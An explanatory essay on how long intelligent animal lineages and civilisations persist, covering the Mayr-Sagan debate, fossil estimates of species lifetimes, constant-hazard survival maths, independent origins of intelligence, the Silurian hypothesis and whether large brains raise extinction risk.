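# How long intelligent lineages, civilisations and artificial minds last, and what ends them

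## What it means for intelligence to last

The longevity of intelligence is how long a line of animals or a society survives after it becomes able to learn and reason well. Evidence about this, and about what ends such lineages and societies, comes from fossils, living animals, the history of states, and the one known technological civilisation, meaning a society whose technology an observer at another star could in principle detect. The same questions now apply to artificial minds, AI systems with broad cognitive abilities, which have a much shorter record.

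A 1995 exchange between Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, and Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, sets out much of the problem. They were arguing about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers listen for radio signals from other civilisations. In *Can SETI Succeed?* (1995), Mayr called the search close to hopeless, mainly because so few species develop high intelligence. If 30 million species are alive today and a species lasts about 100,000 years on average, Earth may have seen as many as 50 billion species since life began. Only one of them founded a civilisation. High intelligence, in Mayr's sense of the term, has evolved only once, although eyes have evolved independently scores of times. He suggested that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, since millions of species survive without it, or it is extraordinarily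 hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

Sagan answered in the same newsletter, and the Planetary Society's magazine reprinted the whole exchange the following year as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). He granted that any particular route to a radio telescope is unlikely, but argued that there may be many routes, and that their chances add up. His sharper objection was that Mayr "cannot have it both ways" when generalising from one planet. If Earth is a fair sample, we should conclude that a planet with life produces a technological species well within the lifetime of its star, because Earth did so with some 5 billion years to spare. If Earth is not a fair sample, it cannot support the figure of one in 50 billion either.

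That seems right. Fifty billion species on one planet are not 50 billion independent trials, because they share ancestors and an atmosphere, and the first species to build cities may stop any other from doing so. Sagan made this last point about societies, using the example of the Aztecs, whom Europeans conquered before anyone could learn whether they would have built radio telescopes. But his own extrapolation also rests on one planet, and he did not claim it was compelling.

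### Origin and persistence

Nearly all of this concerns how intelligence begins, but many readers know Mayr's argument as a claim about how it ends, as a "lethal mutation". The phrase comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky and appears nowhere in the exchange. In *Human intelligence and the environment*, Chomsky (2010) told an audience in North Carolina that Mayr had "basically argued" that intelligence is a kind of lethal mutation. His later essay *Prospects for Survival* introduces the phrase with "In other words", which marks it as his own paraphrase. By 2025, an article from Resilience, *Are we too smart for our own good?*, credited the conclusion to Mayr himself.

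The gloss changes Mayr's argument. In the exchange, Mayr wrote that civilisations are inevitably short-lived, and noted that only one of at least 20 civilisations in the last 10,000 years learned to send signals into space. He did not claim that intelligence destroys the species that have it. Chomsky repeats the 100,000-year species lifespan almost as a limit on how long humanity will last, but Mayr only supposed it, in an "if" clause, to estimate how many species there have been.

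Rarity and short life are easy to confuse because either can explain why few intelligent lineages are alive at once. In a steady state, the number alive at any moment is roughly the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. There would be about ten at a time if one arose every million years and lasted 10 million years, or if ten arose every million years and each lasted one million, so a count alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The same ambiguity affects the Drake equation, a series of factors that astronomers multiply to estimate how many detectable civilisations exist.

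### Four things that can end

Persistence means the continued existence of a trait, a species, a civilisation or an individual mind. Each can end while the others continue, at least in part.

A trait such as intelligence can fade in a population that survives. Zimmer (2004) points out in *When It Pays To Be Dumb* that intelligence uses calories an animal could otherwise put into muscle or fighting disease, and a trait that uses too many can vanish. Fruit flies that researchers bred for long life, for instance, became up to 40 percent worse at learning than ordinary flies, but the strain survived.

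The Neanderthals disappeared after a few hundred thousand years, according to Live Science's *How long do most species last before going extinct?*, but high intelligence continued in *Homo sapiens*. Other humans destroyed the Aztec civilisation, but the species survived. Sagan's individual mind lasted from 1934 to 1996, according to the Spanish edition of the debate, Mayr and Sagan (2010), *El debate entre Ernst Mayr y Carl Sagan acerca de la probabilidad*, but his side of the argument has outlived him. A species can outlive its civilisations and individual minds, but they end when it dies out, unless something else has taken them over.

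A species can also end in the taxonomic record while its descendants survive. *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* distinguishes several cases. A species may bud off a new one and persist alongside it, split into two new species that replace it, or change so much along a single line of descent that taxonomists give the later form a new name, a process called anagenesis. It may also die out and leave no descendants, and only then does the lineage, the line of ancestors and descendants, end.

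*Live Long and Prosper?* (Van den Hoek Ostende, Bilgin and colleagues, 2023) describes a lineage of fossil hamsters from north-eastern Spain, *Democricetodon*, that specialists divide into four successive species, each evolving gradually into the next. The three transitions are "pseudo-extinctions", in which a named species ends but its lineage continues. Added together, the durations of such hamster species roughly equal the ranges of some dormice and squirrels in the same area that specialists class as single species. If humans changed enough over the next million years to be classified as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be counted as extinct, even though intelligence might have continued unaffected. Published species durations therefore tend to understate how long lineages last.

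### Recognising the trait

To tell whether intelligence has persisted, researchers need a way to recognise it. A broad definition counts an animal as intelligent if it changes its behaviour by sound inference from evidence, which covers everything from simple associative learning to formal logic. Fossils can't be tested for this. Researchers who study many species, especially extinct ones, often use the encephalization quotient (EQ) instead, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. An EQ of 2 means the brain is twice as heavy as expected.

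The expected brain mass used to calculate an encephalisation quotient (EQ) comes from a curve fitted to a chosen set of species, so a different set or curve gives different quotients. EQ is actual brain mass divided by this expected mass, which rises with body mass, so a lineage's EQ can fall without its brain shrinking. If expected brain mass rises with the two-thirds power of body mass, a common assumption, then a lineage that doubles in body mass and keeps the same brain mass has a 37 percent lower EQ. This drop doesn't establish that the lineage has become less intelligent. For extinct animals, both brain mass and body mass are estimates.

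Brain size also leaves out how a brain is organised. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* says that a flattened human cerebral cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's one, but it argues that quantity alone doesn't fully explain human intelligence and looks instead to some specialisation, such as the one for language. EQ is usable for comparing large groups of similar animals but is a poor guide to any single species.

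### Base rates and constant hazard

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, called the reference class, before considering the details of a particular case. The choice of class can greatly change the estimate. A table by the palaeontologist David Raup, which *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* reproduces, puts the average life of a species at 11 million years for invertebrates and 1 million for mammals. The estimate for *Homo sapiens* therefore changes about tenfold depending on whether we treat it as an animal or as a mammal.

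For questions of duration the useful base rate is the hazard rate, *h*: the chance per unit of time that something still in existence comes to an end. The simplest assumption is that *h* never changes. Divide a period *t* into *n* short steps. The chance of getting through one step is about 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *ht*/*n*)ⁿ. As the steps become shorter this approaches

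S(t) = e^(−ht)

where S(t) is the chance of surviving for time *t*. The mean lifetime is 1/*h*. Biologists build the same rule into simulations of evolving lineages: *When Can Clades Be Potentially Resolved with Morphology?* draws the waiting time to the next event from this distribution, with a mean equal to the reciprocal of the total rate.

Take a species with a mean lifetime of one million years, so that *h* is one in a million per year. Its chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. Other means give very different prospects:

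| Mean lifetime | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 200,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 0.005% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 82% | 37% |
| 10 million years | 1 in 10 million | 98% | 90% |

Under the formula, half of cases end by 69 percent of the mean lifetime, and only 37 percent reach the mean, because a few very long lives pull it up. The expected remaining lifetime doesn't depend on age, so a species that has already lasted 200,000 years has as long left, on average, as one that appeared yesterday.

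Sagan put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century. If constant, that is a hazard of 5 in a million per year, which gives a mean lifetime of 200,000 years if impacts are the only threat. He expected the hazard to change, because a civilisation that tracks and deflects asteroids changes its own hazard, and he argued that any long-lived civilisation must do so. Natural hazards also vary. Van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues cite work on Spanish small mammals in which bursts of turnover recur about every 2.4 million years. Constant hazard is best treated as a baseline for converting rates into lifetimes and for showing when actual hazards depart from it.

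### How long species last

The fossil record suggests that species last 1 to 10 million years, compared with Mayr's figure of 100,000. In 1995 the ecologist Stuart Pimm and colleagues used the short end of that range to derive a widely used benchmark of one extinction per million species per year, in a passage reproduced in BioNumbers' *Time that a recognized taxa in the fossil record lives*. Pimm later helped to lower the benchmark in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015), which concluded that the typical rate is nearer 0.1. If the risk of extinction is constant over time, that rate implies a mean lifetime of about 10 million years.

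Published estimates of how long mammal groups last vary widely, partly because studies count different things. A genus, the group above the species, lasts until its last species dies out, so genera outlive species. In the fossil database that van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues analysed, the median rodent species lasted 2.53 million years and the median rodent genus 4.03 million.

The effect of body size is less clear. Live Science reports that larger mammals last longer than smaller ones and gives 3.21 million years as the average for mammals of the last 65 million years. Van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues give the same figure, but as a median for large North American mammals only. They also cite a study of European genera in which small mammals lasted slightly longer than large ones, at 2.4 million years against 2.2 million. We therefore can't safely assume that a large animal such as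 a human or an elephant will last longer.

The method used to estimate species lifetimes matters at least as much. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* collects fossil estimates for mammals ranging from 1.8 to 0.4 extinctions per million species-years, or mean lifetimes of roughly 560,000 to 2.5 million years. *Can clade age alone explain the relationship between body size and diversity?* cites an estimate for North American mammals of 0.249 extinctions per species per million years, which implies a mean lifetime of about 4 million years. All such numbers also depend on how taxonomists divide species. Van den Hoek Ostende and colleagues found fifty named species of pocket gophers and their relatives among only 126 fossil occurrences, and suspect that specialists have split the group too finely, which makes each species look short-lived. Taxonomists can also lump species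 together, which makes them look long-lived. One African rodent species with a suspicious range of over 13 million years turned out on revision to be two species in separate genera.

Another problem is survivorship bias, the error that arises when only cases that lasted are available to count. A species that endures for millions of years has more chances to leave a fossil, while one that lives briefly on a single island may leave none. Mayr wrote that the widespread, long-lived species palaeontologists usually meet are "probably exceptional rather than typical". The rodent figures partly reflect this bias, because the analysis left out species with fewer than five occurrences and those known from a single time unit. Other effects make species seem shorter-lived than they are. The last known fossil almost always predates the last living animal, a gap called the Signor–Lipps effect, which *The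 past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* had to correct for species by species. Groups with many living members also look short-lived, because those members have not yet reached their full durations.

Family trees built from DNA offer a partial check because they do not depend on fossils. De Vos and colleagues used such trees to estimate median extinction rates of 0.023 to 0.135 per million species-years, which imply mean lifetimes of about 7 to 43 million years, even further from Mayr's figure. But these trees usually rest on living species, which are survivors, and biologists dispute whether such trees can reveal extinction rates at all. Mayr may still be right about obscure species that leave no trace. For mammals that palaeontologists can count, even the highest extinction rate implies a lifetime more than five times his figure.

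Mayr's estimate that 50 billion species have existed depends on his figure of 100,000 years for the average species' lifespan. If the number of species alive at any time stays as he supposed and each lasts 1 to 10 million years, the total falls to between 500 million and 5 billion. One civilisation among 500 million species is still very few, so this hardly weakens his argument that intelligence rarely evolves. It greatly weakens Chomsky's argument that humans have outlived their allotted time, which also relies on the 100,000-year figure, because with a mean of one million years most species would reach the present age of *Homo sapiens*. Pimm distrusts such averages altogether because some species last much longer than others; blue whales, for example, have existed for about 4.5 million years.

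## How often intelligence has arisen, and whether those lineages kept it

Mayr counted one origin of high intelligence in the history of life. His count holds if the test is whether a species can build a radio telescope, but a less demanding test gives a higher number. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, looked for the abilities on which a technological civilisation depends: general problem-solving, social life, tool use, and culture, meaning behaviour that members of a group learn from each other. He found that at least eight animal lineages acquired them independently: the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), parrots, corvids (crows and their relatives), elephants, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. All eight did so within about the last 100 million years, although animals have existed for almost 600 million.

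Only the apes developed open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves what earlier ones learned. Among birds, New Caledonian crows come closest. They make probes from twigs and leaves to fish for food, and the designs differ from place to place in ways that look like stepwise changes to an older pattern.

### Dating the origins

Behaviour rarely fossilises, so the dates are based largely on skulls. An endocast, a cast of the inside of the braincase, shows the brain's volume and some of its surface detail. Researchers can then calculate an EQ from that volume and an estimate of body mass. Where good skulls are missing, Mussini compares living relatives. If two branches of a family tree share an ability, their common ancestor probably had it too.

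| Lineage | Approximate age of the trait | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Under 100 million years | Brains of living species, fossil body plans |
| Parrots | 30–40 million years | Family tree |
| Corvids | 15 million years or less | Family tree, limb bones |
| Elephants | 30 million years for the first sustained rise in EQ, 8 million for the modern level | Endocasts |
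| Cetaceans | 35 million years for the first rise, 15–20 million for the dolphin group | Endocasts |
| Apes | Under 18 million years | Endocasts |
| Old World monkeys | Under 18 million years | Endocasts |
| New World monkeys | Under 27 million years | Endocasts, family tree |

Whales and elephants have the clearest records. The common ancestor of whales and hippos had an estimated EQ of 0.465, less than half the average for living mammals, and the first fully aquatic whales had an EQ only slightly higher. By about 35 million years ago, the ancestor of all modern whales had an EQ of about 1.4. EQ rose again at the origin of the dolphin group, and dolphins now score 4 to 5, higher than any primate except humans. The early elephant relative *Moeritherium*, from about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of 0.2. Brains and bodies then grew at similar rates until about 30 million years ago, when brains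 began to grow faster than bodies. The common ancestor of elephants and mammoths, about 8 million years ago, probably had an EQ ten times that of *Moeritherium*.

Old World and New World monkeys split more than 36 million years ago. Reconstructions suggest that both lines started with an encephalization quotient (EQ, a measure of brain size relative to body size) of about 1, using a version that corrects for shared ancestry. Living species in both lines score above 3, so larger brains must have evolved separately in each. Brain size later increased independently in apes and Old World monkeys.

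The dates for birds are less certain. The oldest corvid fossils are mostly fragments of limb bones from small birds that may have been no cleverer than ordinary songbirds, so crows' intelligence could be much younger than the corvid family. For parrots, Mussini relies on tool use in both cockatoos and keas, which belong to the oldest surviving branch. If the two evolved tool use separately, the trait is younger than 30 million years and the number of origins rises by one.

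Cephalopods are the hardest case because they have no skulls. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived nearly 600 million years ago and probably had no brain. Mussini argues that octopus intelligence is far younger than that split. The nautilus, which kept its shell and resembles the earliest cephalopods, has a simple ring-shaped brain. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative of octopuses, has a small smooth one, and only some coastal octopuses have the deep folds that go with complex behaviour in vertebrates. Elaborate brains therefore probably appeared after these animals lost their shells, and in some lines only after they settled on the sea floor. This is plausible, but it is inferred from living animals and the date is imprecise. Octopuses also fit the social part of the definition poorly, since many live alone and the evidence that they learn from each other is weak.

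The total depends on how finely we divide the groups. Mussini treats baboons and macaques as separate origins at one point, and does the same for spider monkeys and capuchins at another. He also thinks that octopuses and cuttlefish evolved their more complex brains partly in parallel. Counting each of these separately would give eleven origins.

### Eight survivors and some losses

All eight lineages are still alive, and several have kept the trait for longer than the 1 to 10 million years that an average species lasts. Dolphins, for example, have had large brains for 15 to 20 million years. The trait has evidently outlasted many of the species that carried it.

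The survival of all eight can't be used to estimate how likely such lineages are to die out, however, because Mussini started with living groups and traced them backwards. If the elephants had died out along with the mammoths, the list would have seven entries, all still alive. If eighty lineages had acquired these abilities and seventy-two had died out, the list would still show only the eight survivors.

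There is some reason to expect such losses. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, draw on work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who examined innovations that had evolved repeatedly and fairly recently. Of the groups with a fossil record that had acquired one of these innovations, between 50 and 75 percent contained five species or fewer. A group that small can easily die out and leave no evidence of a separate origin. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly think that such an acquisition had happened only once.

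Mussini denies that survivorship bias explains his pattern. The fossil record misses most species, but it is fairly complete at the level of families, and he finds no extinct family with the necessary combination of abilities outside the relatives of today's intelligent animals. This argument is good for large groups of vertebrates with well-preserved skulls, but weaker for a single species that lasted a million years or for anything without bones. Intelligence may even have arisen separately and been lost among the elephants' own relatives. The deinotheres, an extinct branch that split from the elephant line over 30 million years ago, may have evolved large brains independently, but nobody has detailed endocasts of them.

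The eight lineages have lost some intelligent species. The most striking example is *Palaeoloxodon falconeri*, a dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily about half a million years ago. Its EQ of about 4 is the highest on record for any member of the elephant group and about the same as a dolphin's. Like humans, it matured late, lived long and kept a rounded, juvenile skull shape as an adult. Mussini suggests that it may have had more of the preconditions for civilisation than any other elephant, but it died out, while elephants with lower EQs survive.

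EQ can rise because an animal's body shrinks, even if its brain doesn't grow. Under the two-thirds rule, an elephant lineage that shrank to an eighth of its body mass and kept the same brain would have four times the EQ. The dwarf elephant's EQ may partly reflect a minimum size below which an elephant's brain stops working, although other mammals have shrunk on islands without any rise in EQ.

In some extinct branches of the elephant group, relative brain size rose and then fell. This only suggests that a lineage can lose intelligence, because a growing body alone can lower EQ. Behaviour provides more direct evidence. The biologist Anna Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that closely related species repeatedly gain and lose particular cognitive skills as the benefits and drawbacks of those skills change.

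### An earlier civilisation on Earth

If some intelligent lineages have vanished without trace, one of them might have built an industrial civilisation. Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked in *The Silurian Hypothesis* whether geologists could detect such a civilisation.

Direct remains of a much older civilisation would probably not survive. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of exposed land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Ocean sediments go back only about 170 million years because the sea floor is continually recycled. Fossils are rare enough that a species that has existed for as short a time as *Homo sapiens* might leave none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that there is little chance of finding objects or skeletons more than about 4 million years old.

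Chemical traces spread more widely but are thin and ambiguous. Ocean sediment builds up by a few centimetres per thousand years at best. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology, estimates that 300 years of industry would occupy about a centimetre before burrowing animals stirred it up. Schmidt and Frank expect a layer a few centimetres thick. Such a layer would contain an unusual carbon isotope ratio, a spike in metals, and evidence of rapid warming and a wave of extinctions. But so do layers from 56 million years ago, when temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C, which geologists link to volcanic activity. Nearly every change in those layers is similar in direction and size to the changes humans are causing.

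Some traces would be more distinctive. Plastics and synthetic molecules may last, although nobody knows for how long. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.8 million years and no natural source on Earth, but it would probably take a nuclear war to leave a detectable amount. A civilisation also has to become sustainable to last, which makes its traces fainter. The geological record is therefore poor evidence against either a brief civilisation or a long, sustainable one.

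Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that there was any earlier civilisation, but they suggested another way to test the idea, which was to look for fossil species that could have led to one. Mussini did this. The usual candidates are the troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs that had the largest brains for their body size of any dinosaurs except birds, but their EQs were about the same as those of ostriches and chickens. Flying reptiles had lower EQs than all living birds, and the dolphin-shaped ichthyosaurs had reptilian brains. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing animal from about 255 million years ago, had three times the EQ of other extinct relatives of mammals, but its EQ of 0.52 is well below the average for mammals today. Mammals' bodies grew quickly after the dinosaurs' extinction, but their brains began to catch up only about 10 million years later, so a civilisation in that interval is very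 unlikely.

This is better evidence than the absence of ruins, because a civilisation can be too brief to leave a visible layer in the rock, but the brains it requires took tens of millions of years to evolve in every lineage with a usable record. Mussini's conclusion that humans are most likely the first seems sound if relative brain size tracks intelligence across such distantly related lineages.

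### Whether evolution would produce it again

Mussini also expects others to follow, but this view has serious opponents. In *Paleontological Tests*, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2007) argues against the idea that there is a niche for human-like intelligence and that other species will move into it if it is empty. He calls this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the film in which other apes take over once humans have lost the power of speech.

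Lineweaver's first objection concerns the fossil trend towards larger brains, which Sagan and others cited. Humans chose to plot relative brain size because theirs is the largest. An elephant could plot relative nose length, find that its ancestors' noses had grown longer over time, and conclude that evolution favours trunks. Any extreme trait will show a rising trend in the lineage that has it. Apart from the human line and three exceptions (dolphins, birds, and hoofed mammals grouped with carnivores), the lineages on the standard graph are flat.

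Lineweaver then argues that the exceptions are less independent than they look. The dolphin and human lineages split about 85 million years ago, after sharing some 500 million years of evolution in the genes that build heads and adjust brains. Two lineages that inherit the same genetic controls may well evolve the same change. In a later comment in Inference, he adds that eyes, wings and other famous cases of repeated evolution all fall within one branch of the tree of life, and that human-like intelligence is confined to one species. A popular article in The Conversation illustrates the point with Australia's marsupials, which included counterparts of moles and wolves but not of humans.

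The octopus is the best counterexample to the argument from shared genes, since its last common ancestor with us probably had no brain for evolution to modify. Shared history is also mainly a reason to doubt predictions about other planets. Any future intelligent species on Earth will have the same inheritance as dolphins and crows, which makes intelligence more likely to arise here again.

Lineweaver's point about dolphins is harder to answer. They have had large brains for about 20 million years and have built nothing like a radio telescope. He makes the same point about octopuses, citing 600 million years of separate evolution, but that is how long ago their lineage split from ours, and Mussini dates octopus intelligence much later. Dolphins alone show that a large brain relative to body size does not reliably lead to technology, and that intelligence can last a long time without it.

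Dornhaus separates the two kinds of intelligence more sharply. Learning, navigation, tool use and social recognition have each evolved many times, some of them in insects, because their benefits often outweigh their drawbacks. Human-like intelligence has appeared once among roughly 10 million species. Like Mayr's count, this treats every species as a separate chance for it to evolve, but she grants that Earth had only one chance if the first species to succeed prevents all others. She expects human-like intelligence to be rare mainly because no ordinary benefit seems to explain the human brain. Many large mammals live on the African savannah without anything like it, and early humans did not become noticeably more numerous as their brains grew. She considers sexual selection the most plausible cause, which would make the human brain, like a peacock's tail, an exaggerated and partly arbitrary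 trait that spread because mates preferred it.

That would make a repeat unlikely, but the case for the hypothesis rests largely on the weakness of competing explanations. It also doesn't explain why relative brain size increased so much in dolphins, parrots and crows.

The philosopher Rachell Powell holds a view between these positions. On this view, complex brains and social minds may be common products of evolution, but the abilities behind cumulative culture depend on accidents that are unlikely to recur. *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) examines when repeated evolution counts against the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that a replay of life's history would turn out very differently. *Wonderful Mind* (2023), which Powell co-wrote, argues that accepting repeated evolution does not require believing that evolution progresses towards humans.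 Mussini's eight origins are compatible with Powell's view because they are origins of the preconditions, and the dispute is over how likely the abilities behind cumulative culture are to follow.

Mussini's argument about that step relies on how quickly it happened. The human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage less than 10 million years ago, and it took somewhere between tens and hundreds of thousands of years to get from the common ancestor with Neanderthals to people who made representational art. Steps such as the origin of complex cells lie hundreds of millions of years apart or more. But he measures the speed along the one lineage that succeeded, where even a very unlikely step could have happened quickly, so the speed doesn't show how likely the step was.

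A fairer measure includes the lineages that did not produce a civilisation. The ages in the table for the seven vertebrate groups add up to roughly 130 to 180 million years, depending on which stage counts as the start, and one of those groups produced a civilisation. At that rate, the eight such lineages alive today would together produce a new civilisation-building species every 16 to 23 million years. This estimate is very rough, and probably too optimistic because nobody could make it unless at least one lineage had produced a civilisation.

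A trait that evolved only once was not necessarily improbable. Mills and colleagues list three explanations for anything that seems to have evolved once: it may be improbable, other instances may have died out and left no evidence, or the first instance may have prevented the rest, which they compare to pulling up a ladder after climbing it. They think the third explanation is plausible for human-like intelligence, since modern humans may have driven other human species, including Neanderthals, to extinction.

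### Permanence on an ageing planet

Mussini argues that intelligence would become more permanent on a planet as it ages, even if each civilisation-building species lasted only as long as its predecessors. He expects such species to arise more and more often, so the gaps between them would shrink and their lifetimes would increasingly overlap.

He puts no numbers on this, but they are easy to supply. Suppose that origins occur at random at a rate *r*, and that each species lasts exactly *T* years. At least one is alive today if an origin occurred within the last *T* years. The chance that none did is e^(−rT), by the same reasoning that gave the survival formula for a constant hazard, so the share of time with at least one such species is

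P = 1 − e^(−rT)

With one origin every 10 million years and a lifetime of one million years, *rT* is 0.1 and P is about 10 percent. If origins are ten times as frequent, *rT* is 1 and P is about 63 percent.

| Origins per 10 million years | Share of time with at least one species | Average unbroken presence | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.05 million years | 10 million years |
| 10 | 63% | 1.7 million years | 1 million years |
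| 30 | 95% | 6.4 million years | 330,000 years |

This argument supports only the persistence of intelligence as a trait. It gives no reason to expect our own species or civilisation to last longer. A later intelligent species that evolved from crows would inherit no human knowledge or institutions, unless it found our records and learned to read them.

It also depends on intelligence arising more often over time. Mussini argues that this happens because the number of species has grown exponentially. He models intelligence as a random walk, in which each lineage is as likely to become less intelligent as more. Intelligence cannot fall below zero but has no fixed ceiling, so the range widens over time and its upper end rises. With more lineages, more of them pass any given threshold.

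Palaeontologists disagree about whether the number of species has grown exponentially. Simulations from 2022 support exponential growth, interrupted by mass extinctions and the movement of continents. Other researchers think the number of species levels off, and that the apparent boom on land reflects where and how well palaeontologists have sampled the rocks. If they are right, the random walk alone would still make intelligence more common over time, but more slowly. Mussini concedes that the recent cluster of eight origins would then need a special explanation.

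Even if he is right, the increase could be very slow. He reproduces a 1983 curve in which the highest EQ on Earth doubles about every 51 million years. If origins increased at that pace, a tenfold rise would take about 170 million years. There may be time for it, since he estimates that complex life has 800 to 1,200 million years left.

No data support the assumption of a constant lifetime. Only one species has built a technological civilisation, and that civilisation has not ended, so there are no completed lifetimes to average. Lifetime matters as much as frequency because the formula depends only on their product, *rT*. If origins became ten times as frequent and each species lasted a tenth as long, the share would stay at 10 percent.

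The formula also assumes that one civilisation does not interfere with the next. Mussini explicitly excludes "strong negative (e.g. competitive) feedbacks", but these seem likely. Mills and colleagues describe how an established group can occupy a niche so fully that newcomers never get started, and Lineweaver accepts that the first animals with heads may have suppressed later ones. If a living civilisation blocks all others, and origins resume at the old rate once it has gone, the share becomes *rT*/(1 + *rT*). Ten origins per 10 million years then give a share of 50 percent instead of 63, and thirty give 75 instead of 95.

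Lasting damage would matter much more. The most likely successors to humans are apes, monkeys, elephants, whales, parrots and crows. A civilisation that exterminated most of them would make new civilisations rarer long after its own end. If the rate at which they arise fell from ten per 10 million years to one, the share would drop to about 9 percent, and the average wait for the next civilisation would be 10 million years.

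## Whether big-brained species die out more often

Among the animals most likely to succeed humans, the majority have large brains for their size. Biologists disagree about whether this makes a species more or less likely to die out.

The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that large-brained species last longer. An animal that can learn and invent may find other food in a drought or work out how to avoid a new predator, so it should live longer and breed for more years. González-Lagos, Sol and Reader (2010) tested the prediction about individual lifespan on 493 mammal species in *Large-brained mammals live longer*. Species with larger brains for their body size lived longer and had longer reproductive lives, even after the analysis allowed for metabolism, diet, habitat and how much scientists had studied each species. However, some of the lifespans came from captive animals, which face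 few of the dangers that flexible behaviour might help with. A species can also die out even if its members live a long time.

The cost hypothesis predicts the opposite, because large brains slow reproduction and a population that reproduces slowly takes longer to recover from losses.

### How slow reproduction could end a species

Brain tissue takes time to grow and a lot of energy to run, and breeding experiments have also measured this burden. A mother whose young have large brains carries and nurses them for longer, so she has fewer in her lifetime unless she also lives longer. The young also take longer to mature, which delays the next generation. These effects lower *r*, the fastest rate at which the population can grow in good conditions.

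In 2009, the biologists Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik estimated the maximum population growth rate of 536 species of placental mammals from the number of young a female has each year and the length of her reproductive life. As Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) explain in *The ten-million-year explosion*, Isler and van Schaik found that species with larger brains tended to have lower maximum growth rates. They inferred a "grey ceiling", a brain size beyond which a species recovers too slowly from occasional disasters to survive.

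A population that grows slowly takes longer to recover from a disaster. If it has lost 90 percent of its members and grows at a constant rate *r*, it needs ln 10/*r* years to replace them. This takes about five years if *r* is 0.5 per year and 46 years if *r* is 0.05. A second disaster within those 46 years would strike a population that is still small. If hunters add deaths at a rate of 0.1 per year, the fast-breeding population can still grow at 0.4 per year, but the slow one shrinks at 0.05 per year and halves every 14 years.

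But a low growth rate does not by itself mean a high risk of extinction. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues object that slow-breeding animals often look after their young well and can shape their surroundings, which may protect them. *Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 study of primates, supports part of this objection. It found that the young of larger-brained primates tended to survive better, and that the effect of brain size was about twice as strong as that of body size. Large-brained primates therefore need not have fewer surviving offspring over a lifetime, although their populations still have a lower maximum growth rate.

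Both can be true because growth depends on generation length as well as the number of offspring. If the average newborn female produces R₀ daughters over her lifetime and a generation lasts *T* years, the population grows at roughly ln R₀/*T* per year. If R₀ is 2, a species with a five-year generation grows by about 14 percent a year and one with a 20-year generation by about 3.5 percent. The slower species does well in ordinary times but is at risk when something kills its members faster than it can replace them.

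### Living mammals

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the cost hypothesis on living animals in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016). They collected data on brain mass, body mass, population density, length of pregnancy, age at weaning and litter size for 474 species. They scored each species' extinction risk from 0 ("least concern") to 4 ("critically endangered"), using its grade on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List.

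Their method, path analysis, starts with diagrams in which arrows represent possible causes, for example from brain mass to length of pregnancy and from there to extinction risk. Each diagram implies that certain traits will be unrelated once the analysis holds others constant, and a diagram that fails this test describes the data poorly. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 36 diagrams and corrected for the resemblance between related species. In the diagrams that fitted best, both brain mass and body mass influenced reproduction and population density. Diagrams with no arrow from brain mass to these traits fitted very badly.

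In the best diagrams, species with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with higher extinction risk. Brain size had no detectable direct effect on extinction risk.

That result does not rule out a buffer. In a separate analysis that treated the Red List grades as ordered categories, the estimated direct effect of brain mass was 0.41, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, which is consistent with either substantial protection or substantial harm. The estimates for pregnancy (0.49) and weaning (0.51) were more precise, and their intervals excluded zero.

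The results also differed by type of threat. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, long pregnancies and late weaning were again associated with higher risk, while population density made no clear difference. The cost hypothesis predicts this pattern when hunting adds deaths that a population has to replace. With those traits held constant, larger brains were associated with lower risk, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. Among the 40 species that faced habitat loss without exploitation, no trait predicted risk. Only 11 of them were threatened, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

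Carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals showed the same indirect harm as the full sample. In the 94 primates, a larger brain was also directly linked to higher risk, beyond what slow reproduction and low population density explained. The analysis doesn't identify the cause, but large-brained primates may happen to face more threats. *Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans* tested several traits in 92 primates and found that only the number of threats clearly predicted Red List status. It did not test whether large-brained primates faced more threats, so this explanation is a guess.

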